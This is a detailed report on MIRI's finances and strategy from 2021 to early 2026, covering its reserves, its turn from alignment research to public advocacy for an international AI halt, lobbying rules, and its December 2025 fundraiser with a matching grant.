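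MIRI's account of those years contains an answer to this objection, although MIRI did not present it as one. MIRI lacked a plan in 2021 and 2022. In 2017 it had said that if it ever had more money than it could use for faster hiring, it would probably start new initiatives to tackle the risk from other directions. It did, but not until 2023, two years after the money arrived. Spending faster in 2021 would have meant paying for research that its leaders had given up on. This is a fair defense of the low spending in 2021 and 2022, but it does less to justify the two-year rule in 2024, when MIRI had a strategy and was hiring for it.

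The better defense of a large reserve in 2024 is that MIRI did not know how many of the people who had funded its mathematics would also fund public campaigning. If they would not, it would have to "drastically change" its plans, and a large reserve would give it time to find out. Raising the reserve target also ties up money only once. At a budget of $7 million a year, going from a year and a half of reserves to two years sets aside an extra $3.5 million. That postpones six months of work, which MIRI can still do later unless the catastrophe comes first. The delay matters little to someone who expects the catastrophe in 20 years, but it is a serious loss to someone who expects it in five.

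Outside standards give some support to both sides. US nonprofits are commonly advised to hold at least three to six months of expenses, and MIRI's two years is at least four times that. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, a charity monitor, asks charities to keep the net assets they are free to use below three years of spending. MIRI's total was well over three years in 2021 and 2022, but nearly half of it was under donor restrictions. The unrestricted part was at most 2.4 years of spending at the end of 2021 and 2.3 years at the end of 2022. MIRI stayed under the limit mainly because of the donor's yearly cap on the MKR money. Ordinary guidance also assumes a charity has many regular donors or steady contracts, and MIRI has neither.

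The size of MIRI's reserves depends on whether restricted money is counted. Excluding all of it, the notes to MIRI's 2023 accounts list $10.8 million available within a year, enough for about 20 months at the 2024 rate of spending. That is a strict measure, since $2.5 million of the restricted money was due to become available during 2024. At the end of 2024 MIRI had only $9.0 million in unrestricted money, so its claim to two years of reserves must have included the restricted money. Including it was reasonable, because the last $5.6 million of the MKR gift became available in 2025.

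### The projection for 2024 and what MIRI spent

In its December 2024 update, MIRI projected that it would spend $5.6 million that year. It spent $6.51 million according to its Form 990 and $6.48 million according to its auditors. The last two figures differ because the Form 990 includes $27,581 in investment management fees, which the auditors subtracted from investment income instead.

The gap of about $900,000 between the projection and the result is much harder to explain, because MIRI published the projection only a few weeks before the year ended. Late bills cannot be the reason, because MIRI owed its suppliers only about $110,000 at the end of the year, almost the same as a year earlier. The return lists $280,536 in grants and awards to individuals, which MIRI may have left out of a projection of its running costs. Excluding those grants and awards and the investment fees still leaves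 about $600,000 unexplained.

The balance sheet suggests that the projection was too low, rather than a measure of something narrower than total expenses. MIRI expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserves but had about $15.0 million in cash, investments, cryptocurrency and donations still due, a shortfall roughly equal to the extra spending. Part of the shortfall came from the $340,156 MIRI spent on fixed assets, such as equipment and office improvements, which reduced reserves but did not count as an expense right away. Its investments may also have lost value in the last weeks of the year. The shortfall may have been smaller than the accounts show, because MIRI records cryptocurrency at its value on the day of the gift, and the $136,083 recorded may understate what the coins were worth.

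MIRI's estimate of just over two years of runway assumed the full $16 million. At the same expected spending, $15.0 million would last about 1.9 years, slightly less than the minimum MIRI had set.

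## The new strategy and the December 2024 request for donations

In 2023, MIRI began to put public warnings and government policy ahead of alignment research. It found its 2025 costs hard to forecast because it was building new teams for this work. By the end of 2024, it did not know whether donors who had funded its research would also fund its public warnings.

### Why MIRI turned to the public

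MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a research plan to replace the one that had failed, but its leaders found none that gave them much hope. In February 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an interview to *Bankless*, a podcast popular with cryptocurrency investors. In March, *TIME* published his article calling for an international agreement to enforce an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. According to Stewart (2024), who runs MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing.

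Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the change in a January 2024 strategy update. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected and made them think the world had less time. In a fall 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median guess was that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, would arrive in nine years.

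The public and policymakers had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had spoken out about it. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. As MIRI's hope in a technical solution fell, its hope in a political one rose from a very low level. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked even worse.

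MIRI's main goal became an agreement among the major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not agree, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. Communications work served this goal and ranked above technical research, which MIRI (2023) had said in October was "no longer our top priority". MIRI still drew on its research reputation. When four senators invited Bourgon to a forum on AI risk that winter, Bourgon's (2023) *Written statement* introduced MIRI as a group that studies the technical problems of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

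The attention MIRI received in early 2023 cost it very little, because it came from an article and some interviews by its best-known figure, Yudkowsky, before MIRI had hired a communications manager. This was good evidence that the public would listen to Yudkowsky, but weak evidence that a larger paid team would get more people to listen. Donors who funded the new strategy would mostly be paying for that team.

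One staff member disagreed with the strategy in a footnote to the January update. This person thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. They thought the debate lacked technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, aimed at government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies. They also expected persuading the companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

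Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly welcomed the change. One had hoped for it for a while, but wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do such different work. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would succeed mainly in "dissuading people from doing technical research". Donors who had funded MIRI for its mathematics had reason to worry about this too.

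### New managers, new teams and a departure

Bourgon had been chief operating officer and already ran MIRI day to day. He took over from Nate Soares on a trial basis in February 2023 and officially in June. Soares became president and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen "many hopeful paths". He thought Bourgon was better placed to use the new political openings.

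MIRI filled most of the new posts with people it already employed. It hired Lisa Thiergart to manage research and Gretta Duleba, a former engineering manager at Google, to manage communications, so the reshuffle itself added about two senior salaries. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon also disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each of them a budget to fund the work he favored. These budgets, whose size MIRI did not publish, may help explain why its grants to others rose so sharply in 2023, even as research became a lower priority.

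Many donors could have missed the change. MIRI stopped sending its newsletter in July 2022 and resumed it only in April 2024, three months after the strategy update. Ordinary donations fell by more than half between 2022 and 2023. The lack of a newsletter probably contributed to the fall, but MIRI was also not asking for money then.

By April 2024, MIRI was hiring again. It expected its communications team to grow significantly over the coming year, and it was starting a technical governance team to research how governments could monitor, limit or halt the development of dangerous AI. The governance team had two members, Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and Stewart wrote that MIRI wanted five to eight by the end of the year. He added that because MIRI was growing again, it planned to raise some money in 2024, "potentially" through its first end-of-year fundraiser since 2019.

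Meanwhile MIRI was closing older projects. In May, MIRI (2024) announced the end of the Visible Thoughts Project, for which it had offered a bounty of more than $1 million. At the end of June, the agent foundations team around Scott Garrabrant, co-author of "Embedded Agency", left MIRI. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but no longer expected its work to produce significant results in the time available.

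MIRI considered changing the team's focus or using fiscal sponsorship, but decided against both. In fiscal sponsorship, a charity takes in donations for an independent project and handles its legal and financial paperwork. The researchers would have run their own group on money that donors gave specifically for it. This would have shown fairly directly how much donors still wanted the old research, and it would have required little from MIRI beyond administration.

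In August, Abram Demski, one of the researchers, described what followed in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). He had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. Much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone into the discussions that ended with the team's departure, and later into grant applications and job searches. He opened an account on Patreon, a site where people pay creators monthly, but did not expect it to become his main income. Donors who preferred the mathematical research could now fund it without also funding MIRI's advocacy.

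MIRI has not said what the team cost, and the departure saved at most half a year of the team's salaries in 2024. Outreach rose from less than 4% of MIRI's audited expenses in 2022 to about 27% in 2024. In 2024, the first full year of the new strategy, MIRI spent $810,000 more on outreach than in 2023 and more than covered the increase by cutting other spending by roughly $1.4 million.

### How much MIRI may spend on lobbying

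MIRI is a 501(c)(3) organization, a type of US charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, it may not support or oppose candidates for office, and it may lobby only to a limited extent. Such charities can choose to have their lobbying limit set by a fixed scale based on their yearly spending. The table applies that scale to a budget of $6.5 million, about what MIRI spent in 2024.

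| Part of the year's spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $5 million | 5% | $250,000 |
| Total | 7.3% | $475,000 |

A charity may spend no more than a quarter of the total, about $119,000 here, on urging the public to contact legislators. The allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A charity that goes over its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that goes far over it for several years can lose its tax exemption. Charities that do not choose the scale fall under an older, vaguer rule that lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what they do.

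These limits restrict MIRI less than they seem to, because the law defines lobbying narrowly, as trying to influence specific legislation. A book or an interview arguing that governments should halt AI development does not count unless it takes a side on a particular bill or proposal. Nor do comments to a federal agency about its own rules, which made up much of the governance team's early work. Even the international agreement that MIRI wants becomes "legislation" only once the president's representatives begin to negotiate a treaty that the Senate would have to approve.

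MIRI said its tax status left it "somewhat limited" and that it worked closely with other organizations that were freer to advocate. Some of these are 501(c)(4) organizations, which can lobby without limit but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts. MIRI's donors could deduct theirs, but nearly all of their money had to pay for persuasion and research, so anyone who mainly wanted to fund lobbying had better options.

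### The fundraiser MIRI planned and dropped

In December 2024 MIRI announced that it would publish a short update instead of the formal fundraiser it had planned. It expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years and more than it had usually held at the start of a fundraiser. Earlier in the year it had expected to have less than two years of reserves by then. MIRI said the result was better because its costs had come in under forecast and the stock and bond markets had done well.

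The first reason turned out to be wrong, since MIRI's later accounts showed that it spent about $900,000 more in 2024 than the update projected. The second was sound, since MIRI's investments earned $1.42 million that year, enough to cover about two and a half months of its expected 2025 spending. MIRI must have expected some return, so only part of this was a surprise. But its margin above two years was so small that a few hundred thousand dollars could put it above or below that mark.

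MIRI expected to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025, depending mostly on hiring. The table shows how long its reserves would last if spending then stayed level, starting from either the $16 million MIRI had projected for the end of 2024 or the roughly $15 million it held at that point.

| Reserves at the end of 2024 | Runway at $6.5 million a year | Runway at $7 million a year |
|---|---|---|
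| $16 million | 2.5 years | 2.3 years |
| $15 million | 2.3 years | 2.1 years |

All four results are above two years, and those in the upper row are well above. MIRI's own estimate was lower because it expected to keep growing. After a year at the forecast rate, $16 million would leave $9 million to $9.5 million. If MIRI expected that to last only a little over one more year, it must have had a 2026 budget of about $8 million to $9 million in mind.

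Under its plans for 2025, MIRI's reserves would last three to five months longer than its two-year minimum, and the growth it hoped for in 2026 would use up most of that difference. MIRI needed new donations to pay for that growth, but it was putting off the fundraiser that would have shown whether it could afford to grow, partly because it still had enough money to start.

December 2024 was also a good month to ask for donations, because Bitcoin passed $100,000 for the first time that month, and MIRI's largest gifts from individuals had come during the cryptocurrency booms of 2017 and 2021. The rising markets that made MIRI feel it could wait had also made some of its most likely supporters richer. MIRI did not discuss this in its update.

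### What the donations could tell MIRI

In December 2024, MIRI asked for donations without holding a fundraiser. It wrote that it was not in urgent need of money, but that donations and "expressions of donor interest" would be especially useful over the next few months. It planned to treat them as an early sign of whether it could expand its teams.

MIRI hoped that the new work would be easier to fund than the old, because the risk of human extinction from AI had received far more scientific and popular attention in the previous two years and the case for the new strategy was simpler. Donors no longer had to judge whether some unusual mathematics might one day help to align a superintelligence. MIRI now argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it soon, that few scientists were saying so plainly, and that MIRI could. If it did not raise the money, it would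 have to scale back.

A weak response to this test would mean very little. Suppose that 100 past donors read the update. In an ordinary fundraiser, perhaps 60 would give if most of them liked the new strategy, and perhaps 20 if few did. If only one in ten of those willing donors gives to an organization that says it can manage without the money, the numbers fall to six and two, and chance could easily account for the difference. Many supporters of MIRI also care about other groups working on AI risk, so "no urgent need" was a sensible reason for them to give elsewhere that year.

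MIRI would have learned much more from a strong response, since people would have given without a deadline, a target or matching money to push them. It did not get one in 2024, when its contributions fell to half of the 2023 total. But MIRI had asked for a response over several months, so the 2024 total covers only the beginning of its test. The accounts also do not separate gifts made after the update from earlier ones.

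MIRI had also received most of its 2019 contributions from Open Philanthropy, so whether its 2019 funders would pay for advocacy depended largely on that one institution. Open Philanthropy had justified its larger grants by the promise of MIRI's mathematics, and none of that reasoning applied to articles and podcasts. The best way to learn what such a funder thought was a private conversation, so the request for expressions of interest was more useful here than the request for donations. A promise is less of a commitment than a gift, but MIRI would have learned more from one serious promise of $1 million than from several hundred small donations.

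Waiting to fundraise was still defensible. In 2024 MIRI had new staff and several unfinished projects. If a fundraiser had failed, MIRI could not have known whether donors disliked the strategy or wanted to see some of the work first. A public failure might also have discouraged others from giving. By telling its supporters that it could manage without their money, MIRI also left them free to help groups that were running out of money.

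Waiting left MIRI less time to adjust if donors refused. If it spent its forecast budget and raised almost nothing in 2025, it would end that year with $9 million to $9.5 million, or about $1 million less if it started with the $15 million it turned out to have. That is close to one year of spending at the larger size it was planning. If donors had clearly refused in December 2024, MIRI would have had two years to shrink or change course, but a refusal a year later would leave it about half that time, with more people on the payroll.

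### Complaints about a thin year

Readers on both forums where MIRI posted the update noticed how little it reported. On LessWrong, one reader followed its links and counted two papers from the governance team and four media pieces featuring Yudkowsky. One paper was about ways to verify an international agreement on AI, and the other was about the limits of safety tests. The media pieces included an appearance on PBS and a four-hour video with the scientist Stephen Wolfram. When the reader asked whether that was everything, a member of MIRI's communications team replied that it was not, but that public output for the year had been "quite small".

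On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader found it unusual that an end-of-year review had "barely any details" of what the organization had done, and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups working on AI risk. MIRI accepted the criticism. It said much of the year's energy had gone into "revving up", which meant hiring, starting teams, moving to a larger office and working on "rock content", meaning large, lasting projects rather than quick responses to the news. It said it would announce those projects later.

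The reader's count on LessWrong was too low. MIRI's newsletters for May and June 2024 also list the governance team's responses to three US agencies, the United Nations and a group of senators, which the update didn't mention. Even with those, the public record is modest for an organization that spent about $6.5 million. But the explanation was reasonable. A book takes longer than a year to write, and the one MIRI had in progress came out in September 2025. The governance team had also started the year with two people.

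MIRI further weakened its own test when it answered the question about donors by writing that it was "reasonable for donors to wait" until it made a proper call for funds the next year. MIRI most needed to learn the views of skeptics, but after this reply it could not treat their silence as a refusal.

The complaint came back a year later, when MIRI held its fundraiser and a reader on the same forum asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. The reader believed MIRI had deliberately kept most of its work private, and thought this might be reasonable with large private donors but was a poor way to raise "substantial public money". MIRI's secrecy dated from 2018 and applied to research it had mostly given up, but it still reduced trust in MIRI among the people it now wanted to reach.

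### Buterin and the Future of Life Institute

A later dispute suggests how a donor from the earlier period could react to a turn toward politics. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave about half of his remaining Shiba Inu tokens to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. On 13 March 2026, he publicly criticized what FLI had become. CoinDesk reported his post the same day (Malwa, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest*).

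Buterin had expected FLI to raise $10 million to $25 million from the tokens, because so few people were trading them, but it raised about $500 million. He had liked its plan, which covered all the major risks and included work on peace and on improving public reasoning. FLI then made cultural and political action its main method, a change he called an "internal pivot." According to Buterin, FLI argued that AI was advancing fast and that it had to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. FLI had not responded to CoinDesk by the time CoinDesk published its report.

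Buterin objected partly to FLI's methods. FLI wanted developers to build safeguards into AI models and into machines that make biological material, so that they would refuse dangerous requests. Buterin thought people would get around these safeguards, and that governments would then be tempted to ban open-source AI and back one trusted company against everyone else. He also warned that regulation tends to exempt national security agencies, which can themselves be a source of the danger. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* quotes his broader worry that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" could backfire and lead to results that are "authoritarian and fragile".

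This resembles what MIRI feared in 2024. Buterin had given to both organizations in the same month, and both later moved toward politics because they thought advanced AI was coming soon. Some of his objections apply to MIRI at least as much as to FLI. MIRI wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development everywhere, and to resume it only when they can keep such systems from malicious or careless people. That would rule out releasing the most advanced models openly, which is one of the outcomes he warned about. He had recently put about $40 million toward secure hardware and other technology for privacy and computer security instead.

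Other objections fit MIRI less well. A halt that applied to every company would not put one favored company ahead, and MIRI could not accept an exemption for military AI without defeating the agreement's purpose. "Big money pools" hardly describes MIRI either, since Buterin gave it $4.4 million of Ethereum, while FLI raised more than 100 times as much from his tokens. Buterin did not reject all advocacy. He said a recent FLI declaration on "pro-human" AI had "heartened" him because it brought together people from across US politics and from America, Europe and China.

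He did not mention MIRI in the remarks that either outlet reported, so the episode does not show that he would refuse to fund it. But it shows that a donor can share an organization's fear of AI and still object strongly to its politics, and MIRI's simpler pitch does not address that kind of disagreement. Someone who accepts every step of the argument about extinction may still think a worldwide halt would be dangerous or impossible to enforce.

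Buterin had raised his concerns with FLI several times before he made them public. He had already given the money, so he could do little more than criticize. MIRI's donors of 2021 were in much the same position. MIRI began turning to advocacy two years after it received its largest gift. The only condition it reported on that gift was a spending schedule, so the money helped pay for its work in 2023 and 2024, during the change.

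## The December 2025 fundraiser

In December 2025, MIRI held its first formal fundraiser in six years. The last $5.6 million of the anonymous investor's gift had become available that year, and no other payment of that size was due. MIRI still did not know whether the people who had paid for its research would pay for public warnings and policy work. MIRI (2025) asked for $6 million by midnight on 31 December, with a stretch target of $10 million.

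### How MIRI arrived at $6 million

MIRI set a target of $6 million, based on its rule of holding two years' spending in reserve. Its median forecast for 2026 spending was $8 million, so it wanted $16 million, and it expected to finish 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match donations up to $1.6 million, so donors would have to give the other $4.4 million.

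MIRI may have chosen the stretch target the same way. At the upper end of its forecasts, it would spend a little over $10 million a year. Raising $10 million would have brought its reserves to $20 million, about two years of spending at that level.

MIRI already had $10 million, enough to cover 2026 at the median budget with $2 million left, so it did not need any of the $6 million to get through the year. The size of the target depended mostly on the two-year rule. If MIRI had aimed for a year and a half of spending, which it had considered enough in 2017, it would have needed $12 million, and the target would have been $2 million. Planned growth also raised the target. Two years at MIRI's 2025 spending rate would have cost $14.2 million, for a target of $4.2 million.

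MIRI was asking donors for twice what they had given during the drive in 2017, its best year. They gave about $2.2 million then, not counting matching money.

The $10 million is more than MIRI's earlier figures imply. MIRI had projected reserves of $16 million for the end of 2024 and expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, which would leave $8.9 million. It turned out to have roughly $15 million, which would leave $7.9 million. So MIRI must have expected about $2.1 million of income during 2025, apart from the fundraiser. That is close to its 2024 income of about $2.02 million, which consisted of $1.42 million from investments and about $600,000 in contributions. The final part of the MKR gift does not help explain the difference, because MIRI had already counted that money in its reserves.

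The spending figure of $7.1 million was slightly above the $6.5 million to $7 million range that MIRI had given a year earlier. The gap between the range and the spending figure was much smaller than in 2024.

### The 2026 budget

MIRI published a short breakdown of the $8 million. Its rounded figures add up to $8.1 million.

| Area | People | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | $1.3 million | $1.2 million | $2.6 million |
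| Outreach | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Research | $2.1 million | $0.2 million | $2.3 million |

MIRI planned to spend about two thirds of the money on people. New staff accounted for $600,000 to $1 million, which covers most or all of the $900,000 increase over 2025. The communications team had roughly seven full-time employees, including Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI said it might add one or two people or "many more", depending partly on how much it raised.

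Donors who remembered MIRI's mathematical work could misread the budget's "research" line, most of which pays for the technical governance team. MIRI said it still supported only a small amount of technical alignment research in-house. Outreach would take about 40% of the budget, up from about 27% of audited expenses in 2024, although MIRI may have defined the categories slightly differently.

### What MIRI offered as results

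Readers had complained a year earlier that MIRI had little to show for 2024, but in December 2025 it could point to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares published that September. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Yudkowsky and Soares gave interviews to podcasts and news programs with audiences in the millions, including Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's. The book's endorsers included Whoopi Goldberg, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the political strategist Steve Bannon. MIRI told donors that journalists had been sharply divided, with some calling the book essential and others dismissing it.

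The governance team had first asked whether anyone could monitor the computing power that frontier AI needs, and what an international halt would look like. With others at MIRI, it had then written a draft treaty, which MIRI published alongside the book, and later expanded it into a draft international agreement with supporting articles. The next step was to write proposals specific enough for politicians to use, for example on the laws a government would need to pass before it could require chips with tamper-proof monitoring.

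The third kind of result was access to officials. MIRI's staff had briefed policymakers, answered requests for comment from government agencies and taken part in working groups on the EU's code of practice for AI. In the days before the appeal, a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited Malo Bourgon to testify. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board invited the governance researcher Aaron Scher to speak about verification. Several members of Congress had told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking.

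This is good evidence that MIRI could get attention, which had been in doubt in 2024, when its best evidence was a few weeks of publicity around one article. It is much weaker evidence that MIRI was changing what governments do. AI had become far more capable and more prominent in the news in those years, and other groups were warning about it, so politicians would have heard more about the danger even without the book. MIRI acknowledged that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence, and that it did not yet know how much its talks with policymakers would lead to action. It also wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked.

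### Why a bestseller did not pay for itself

The bestseller written by MIRI's leaders had not reduced its need for donations. MIRI said in December that it had spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book had earned. Authors usually receive an advance from the publisher and earn further royalties only after sales have covered it. Soares and Yudkowsky said in *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?* that they had spent the whole advance on publicity for the book and that any royalties would go to MIRI to repay it for staff time.

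Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, could still help MIRI's finances through donations. They acknowledged this as a possible conflict of interest, since MIRI pays their salaries out of donations from people who take the danger from AI seriously. MIRI put a link to the fundraiser at the top of the book's website. From MIRI's point of view, it was spending money to spread an argument and hoped that some of the people it persuaded would fund more of the work.

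### A match that MIRI could lose

Many matching offers are less generous than they sound. Suppose a rich supporter has already decided to give a charity $100,000, and the charity announces that the supporter will match the next $100,000 of donations. The supporter will usually give the full amount even if nobody else donates, so donors who think they are doubling their gifts don't change how much the supporter gives.

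The Survival and Flourishing Fund's offer was different because MIRI would receive nothing from it without donations. Under the rules in the fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, a group that raises half the sum gets half the match. The donations must reach the recipient between the announcement of the pledge and the deadline, and they cannot come from the fund or from Jaan Tallinn, who was funding the match.

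Applicants choose most of the terms of their matching pledges. MIRI asked for a one-to-one match with the earliest available deadline, 31 December. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 29 groups with pledges that year, of which only four had that deadline and MIRI had the largest pledge. Other groups had until as late as the following September. An early deadline gives donors a reason to act, but it also left MIRI only one month of public campaigning to earn the whole sum.

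A donor who cared about AI risk in general still had reasons to discount the match. The fund counts gifts that people had already planned to make, if the money arrives in time. Tallinn would also have kept whatever MIRI did not claim, and he could have given it to other groups in a later round. Each matched dollar did bring MIRI a second one, but part of that second dollar might otherwise have gone to another organization the donor would also have wanted to support.

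The exact award was $1,607,000, which MIRI usually rounds to $1.6 million. The fund lists it as a matching pledge of $1,392,000 and an earlier "speculation grant" of $215,000. The fund makes speculation grants quickly, before a round ends, and it attached matching conditions to some of that year's. MIRI's probably had one, since MIRI told donors that it would receive the grant only if they matched it.

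### How the fund chose MIRI

The fund relies on a small group of evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. In 2025 there were twelve, divided into the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve that estimates the value of the next dollar after the applicant has received a given amount. The recommenders discuss and revise their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much of his money he would like each of them to direct. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money and produces a figure for every applicant, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

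Asking for a match raises an applicant's score. The software divides the value of the award with outside donations by the value of the award alone, then multiplies the recommenders' curves by that ratio. If every dollar were equally useful, a one-for-one match would double the curves, because each of Tallinn's dollars would come with another. The actual effect is smaller, because later dollars are usually less useful than earlier ones and the software allows for the chance that the applicant will not raise the full amount. MIRI therefore took on some risk in return for a larger possible award.

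The Freedom Track supplied $1,561,000 of the award, or 97%. This was the largest sum any track recommended for an applicant on the published list. The Main Track supplied $46,000 and the Fairness Track nothing. Bourgon and Soares were both recommenders that year, but they sat on the Main Track, so their group was responsible for very little of the award. This reduces the apparent conflict of interest, although they could still talk to the other recommenders throughout the round.

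The fund also calculates what an average of all twelve recommenders would have given, which for MIRI was zero. The fund says its method favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so MIRI must have had at least one strong supporter among the recommenders and little support from the rest.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was a member of the Freedom Track. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) explained that in choosing groups that season he concentrated on those helping to ensure that AI "does not kill everyone", and saw the most value in those that influence the policies of governments and AI companies. MIRI's new work fits that description closely. He also valued research in the style of the agent foundations team that had left MIRI in 2024.

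Mowshowitz also argued that donors should not hold back because a group has $10 million in the bank. If donors give only to organizations about to run out of money, he wrote, they punish the careful ones and encourage others to put their best work at risk. He thought that people who must keep justifying themselves to funders do worse work. He warned, though, that he had been short of time, could not investigate every promising application seriously and had to rely on rules of thumb.

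The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) is less encouraging. The fund simulated how its recommenders would have distributed more money. Out of an extra $5 million, MIRI would have received $30,000. Out of an extra $15 million, it would have received $160,000, while METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, would have received $1.21 million. MIRI was asking the public for $4.4 million in the same season.

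The recommenders may have thought that $1.6 million was enough for an organization with MIRI's savings, or the few who favored MIRI may have had little influence over the extra money. Either way, the recommenders as a group did not see MIRI as badly short of funds, and MIRI justified the rest of its target by its goal of a two-year reserve, which they had no particular reason to share.

Other donors reached MIRI's position by their own reasoning. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that misaligned AI was the largest threat to humanity's survival and that policy and advocacy were much more neglected than technical research. He wanted a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until someone could prove it safe. That is almost exactly MIRI's program, but a donor who accepts it must still choose between MIRI and other groups that campaign for similar things.

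### The argument about outputs and costs

MIRI posted its appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers expect charities to show what they achieve per dollar. One reader asked for a list of past outputs and budgets, and wrote that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still say what kind of work they were, how many hours they had taken and whether they had led to anything.

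A MIRI employee, speaking for himself, replied that people overestimated the role of secrecy. He said MIRI published some outputs and budget figures but not complete lists, because it wanted to stay flexible. It tried unusual projects that each had a small chance of success, and it did not want to justify every one in advance or limit itself to work whose benefits were easy to demonstrate. He said some donors would pay for a series of experiments, most of which would fail, but he thought those who wanted to buy a specific, known product "should rightly send fewer of their dollars to MIRI".

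The reader was not satisfied, arguing that many organizations change direction or run one-off projects and that funders still expect them to explain themselves. The reader asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell, which failures had been reasonable bets, how MIRI had divided its budget among the projects, and what they showed about the team's ability to carry out new ones.

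The employee gave his personal verdicts:

- The agent foundations team had been a clear success, because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency among people who work on AI.
- The book had also been a clear success.
- The research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, though it had produced "(essentially) nothing".

He added that projects worked only when somebody with a clear vision owned them, that small, well-defined projects succeeded more often than large, vague ones, and that MIRI's guesses about its chances were fairly accurate. He said MIRI usually decided whether something was worth doing and then looked for the money. He did not think the past helped much in judging future projects, since MIRI meant to try things it had never done before.

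His defense is reasonable for future work. Nobody could have predicted the book's effect precisely enough to put it in a spreadsheet, and a funder who insisted on such a prediction would never have paid for it. But the reader was mostly asking about the past. MIRI could have published what the book or the failed research push cost without limiting what it did next. It told donors that the book had cost far more than it earned but gave neither figure. The claim about accurate guesses is also hard to believe without a record of the guesses.

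The verdict on the agent foundations team also needs qualifying. Soares and Yudkowsky had stopped sponsoring the team in 2024 because they no longer expected significant results in time. Both judgments can be right, since good research can arrive too late to help, but a donor trying to learn from MIRI's record would want to know whether MIRI was judging the work by its quality or by its timeliness.

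Another critic said that MIRI had never explained why the conclusions behind its appeal had stayed the same when AI technology had changed so much. Yudkowsky had formed his views before deep learning, the method behind today's AI, in which engineers train large networks on data instead of writing out rules. The critic added that an organization seeking $6 million to $10 million to influence world policy should expect hard questions, but later withdrew some recollections of what Yudkowsky had said about deep learning years before.

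The employee answered that MIRI's case had never depended on the method. He said that any system able to do what people hope for from superintelligence would be very hard to make safe, and that training a system without understanding its inner workings makes the problem worse. A third reader replied that "hard to make safe" was much weaker than the book's claim that everyone will die. The reader thought MIRI would need detailed arguments about how real AI systems work to support the stronger claim, and that its record of predictions was relevant to whether donors should trust those arguments.

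This disagreement helps explain why the dispute over outputs was so hard to settle. People who already accept that superintelligence would kill everyone may be willing to fund ten strange projects in the hope that one works, but those who doubt it have to ask whether MIRI's judgment is good, and the natural way to check is to look at what it did with its earlier money.

### What came in

MIRI received $1,802,437 from donors and claimed the whole match. It reports the total as $3,402,437, or 57% of the target, and elsewhere as $3,409,437, where it uses the exact amount of the fund's award. MIRI said progress was slow at first and most of the money came in the last week.

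| Period | Donations | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 25 December | $514,853 | 29% |
| 25 to 30 December | $705,157 | 39% |
| 31 December | $582,427 | 32% |

The end of the tax year always draws late gifts, but the match added to the pressure to give before the deadline. On these figures, nearly $1.1 million in matching funds was unclaimed on the morning of 25 December, and about $380,000 on the morning of the last day. In 2017, donors had used up the main matching offer within two weeks, so it did not match gifts made later in the month.

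MIRI may have qualified for the full match by a very small margin. Its first count, in January 2026, came to just over $1.6 million. It later added $200,000 from checks that donors had mailed before the deadline, employers' matching money and other gifts that arrived in the first quarter. The fund's published rules count only money that has arrived by the deadline, so much of that $200,000 might not have counted toward the match. If the fund relied on the January count, even fairly small gifts made a difference to whether MIRI collected the full match.

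About 350 people gave an average of around $5,150. The average gift differed greatly between old and new supporters. The overall average is also a poor guide to what a typical donor gave, because only about 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more.

| Donors | Number | Share of the money | Approximate amount | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
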